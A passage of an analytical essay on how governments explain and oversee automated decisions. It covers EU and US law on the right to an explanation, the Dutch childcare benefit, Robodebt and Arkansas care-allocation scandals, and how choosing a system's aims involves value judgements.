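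He gives two examples of better roles. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would distinguish them. The doctor then uses the test results to explain the diagnosis, without mentioning the system. At a health insurer, another system pays claims that score highly, and an employee examines all the others without the system's help. The insurer pays many of those too, and whenever it rejects a claim, a person can explain why.

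This is the most practical of the proposals, but the insurer's arrangement depends on what happens to people the system does not approve. Suppose two groups of 10,000 families claim a benefit, and 8% of each group have made a mistake in their paperwork. If a system sends 30% of the first group and 10% of the second to an official, she will find about 240 mistakes in the first group and 80 in the second. She can correctly explain all 320 decisions without referring to the system. But families in the first group are three times as likely to lose money for the same mistakes, and only the choice of whom to check explains why. When a check can cost people money or delay a payment they need, the choice of whom to check also needs reasons.

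### What European and American law requires

European law gives people some of what Vredenburgh asks for. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Its non-binding preamble also mentions an explanation of the decision, and lawyers argued for years about how much that added.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of this question on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* (a translated title, in which "must not" means "need not"), Dun & Bradstreet can keep its algorithm secret but must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. If it claims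 that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs its interests against hers. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, according to a passage of the judgment reproduced by the German data protection site datenschutz notizen.

The court also held that handing over a complicated formula is not enough, but that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which a company can do even for an opaque network. The duty to explain covers only decisions made without real human involvement. A 2023 case made the duty harder to avoid by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

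Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers a list of high-risk uses, including decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. It excludes systems that help run infrastructure such as water supplies, so its scope roughly matches the distinction between decisions about people and decisions about the world.

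Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for the rest. Those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86, so a claimant could argue that she already has the right to an explanation. An authority could reply that the definition of a high-risk system does not apply yet. Until a court decides, December 2027 is the safer date to plan around.

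The United States has no general law of this kind, and people there have mostly relied on the constitutional right to due process. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after the judge saw a high risk score from COMPAS, whose formula is secret. He argued that he could not challenge a formula he was not allowed to see. In 2016 the state's supreme court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the answers that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it held that a score may not determine a sentence, and it required written warnings to judges, including one that the formula is secret.

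Teachers in Houston had more success in court a year later. Their school district could dismiss them for low scores from a private company's statistical model, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. A federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He rejected their separate claim that using the scores at all was irrational. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that the teachers could not verify.

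The judges in both cases were mainly concerned with whether people could check and answer the evidence against them. A well-documented neural network could still fail that test, and so could a simple formula that its owner keeps secret.

### Three systems that took away money or care

In a 2026 comment piece, Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, cite three scandals to show what happens when governments delegate decisions to algorithms. The official findings support much of their criticism, but also show that the scandals involved very different kinds of systems.

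The Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score claims for childcare benefit and sent the highest-scoring claims to officials for checking. The model may or may not have been a neural network. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the administration had handled nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way. For example, the model used whether a claimant was Dutch as an indicator of risk.

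Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that the system wrongly accused about 35,000 families, but officials made the accusations. Many of these came from investigations of childcare agencies, not from the model. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that officials had treated whole groups of parents as suspects and had applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not document €600 of her costs might have to repay the full amount. The country's highest administrative court upheld this rule until 2019. The committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

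Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did not learn anything. It took a person's income for the year from tax records and divided it by the number of fortnights:

assumed income per fortnight = annual income / 26

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefit. The formula spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. (Vredenburgh's account has 24 fortnights in a year, but there are 26.) If the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, the formula gives her an entitlement of only A$200. She received A$600, so over 13 fortnights the formula produces a debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

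Under the scheme, the government pursued about 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging before the scheme began. The authorities left recipients to disprove the debts, often with payslips from years earlier. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won, but the department neither challenged those rulings in court nor stopped averaging.

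Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help at home a disabled person needed. The state then switched to software that used rules written by people to place each person in a category with a fixed allowance, based on answers from an assessment. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report cuts of 20% to 50% in Arkansas and Idaho. Court cases in Arkansas revealed that the software left out problems caused by diabetes and handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. In 2018 a state judge struck the system down because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. Vredenburgh uses this notice procedure to illustrate how people influence rules.

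| | Netherlands | Australia | Arkansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Self-learning risk model | One division | Sorting rules written by people |
| Who decided | Officials, after the model or an investigation picked out a case | Largely automatic | The software set the hours |
| Main fault | Nationality as a risk factor, and a rule that took back the whole benefit | Treating uneven income as even | Errors in the software, and allowances that did not fit people's needs |
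| Challenges | Courts upheld the rule until 2019 | Some people won, but the scheme continued | Lawsuits ended the system |

Opacity was not the main cause of the false debts in Australia, because the method, which divided annual income by 26, was easy to understand. Accurate records of fortnightly income would have prevented most of these debts, and Vredenburgh notes that campaigners helped people correct them by publicising the method. In the Netherlands, removing nationality from the model would have distributed the checks more fairly, but every parent caught by a check would still have faced the repayment rule. The Arkansas system used rules written by people, not a neural network, but it was still opaque to those who lost care because they could not find out how the rules applied to them.

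All three authorities acted first and left people to prove them wrong. Appeals existed, at least in form, but they did not stop the harm quickly or correct the rule for everyone else. A better appeal would suspend the debt or the cut while someone examined the case. If the appeal exposed a fault, the authority would have to look for everyone else the fault had affected.

This does little to defend neural networks, because their mistakes can be harder to trace. Lawyers in Arkansas could trace the mistake about cerebral palsy by comparing the software with the rules people had written. If a network had learned to give the same condition too little weight, there would be no faulty line of code to find. Its victims would need outside evidence, such as a comparison of the hours of care it gave with the hours nurses thought people needed.

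### Questions of fact and choices of aim

Some governments plan to delegate much more than this. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it intends, within two years, to run half of its government services on AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh quote the plan's description of AI as an "executive partner" that "analyzes, decides, executes, and improves in real time". They call the plan reckless. They argue that an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, and that by then the cause may be impossible to trace because each step depends on earlier ones. They also object that the government will judge ministries by how quickly they adopt AI, which does not measure whether services improve.

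Their examples show that such harm can happen, but not how often the Emirates' agents would cause it. "Half of services" could mean decisions as minor as renewing a parking permit or as serious as cutting off a disabled person's care. A sensible plan would specify which decisions the agents may make and what they are supposed to achieve.

A system may be good at answering the factual questions in a decision, such as whether the river will flood, how many claimants have understated their income, or how long a patient takes to wash and dress. These are questions of fact even when they are hard to answer. Deciding what to do also depends on what people want and whom they are prepared to burden.

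The evacuation shows where the two separate. Suppose a flood would kill ten people if everyone stayed, and moving frail patients out of the hospital would probably kill one. If p is the probability of a flood, evacuating saves lives on average when

p × 10 > 1

so the town should leave if p is above 10%. One councillor accepts this. Another thinks that a death caused by the town's own order is twice as bad as one caused by the river, which raises her threshold to 20%. The network gives a probability of 15%. The councillors agree about the forecast and disagree about the evacuation, and a perfect record of calibration would not help to settle it.

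When engineers choose what a system should predict or maximise, they often settle such questions without noticing. Lazar warns that people will miss these value judgements if they look only at the system's outputs. The Dutch repayment rule could have introduced one through the data. If the records label every parent with a missing invoice as a fraudster, a network trained on them learns to predict missing invoices. It may do so very accurately, but the legislature should decide whether a missing invoice counts as fraud.

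Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, distinguishes administrative errors, such as bad data and poor calibration, from political errors, which are failures to decide openly how to weigh, say, efficiency against equality. He imagines a city that lets one system manage traffic, energy, budgets and police patrols, and set its own intermediate goals. The system gradually shifts investment towards districts that already do well. It sends patrols where the records show the most incidents, and the patrols then record more incidents there. An official who reviews the decisions one at a time finds nothing to correct, because no single decision looks wrong.

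Santoro therefore thinks human review at the end of the process comes too late. He would have governments set limits before they switch a system on, including what it may optimise, which data it may use, when it must hand a case to a person, and when they must shut it down. This returns the choice of aims to people who have to answer for it. It works only if those people understand what they are approving. "Optimise emergency response", for example, could mean the shortest average wait or the shortest wait for the remotest village.

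A system could also help people choose aims by working out what each option would cost and who would pay. It might even predict what residents would choose. Suppose a network could forecast the result of a local referendum on a flood barrier with 99% accuracy. The council would almost always make the same decision by following the forecast as by holding the vote. But on Lazar's view, even a correct forecast would not give the council the authority to spend the money, because that authority comes from the vote.
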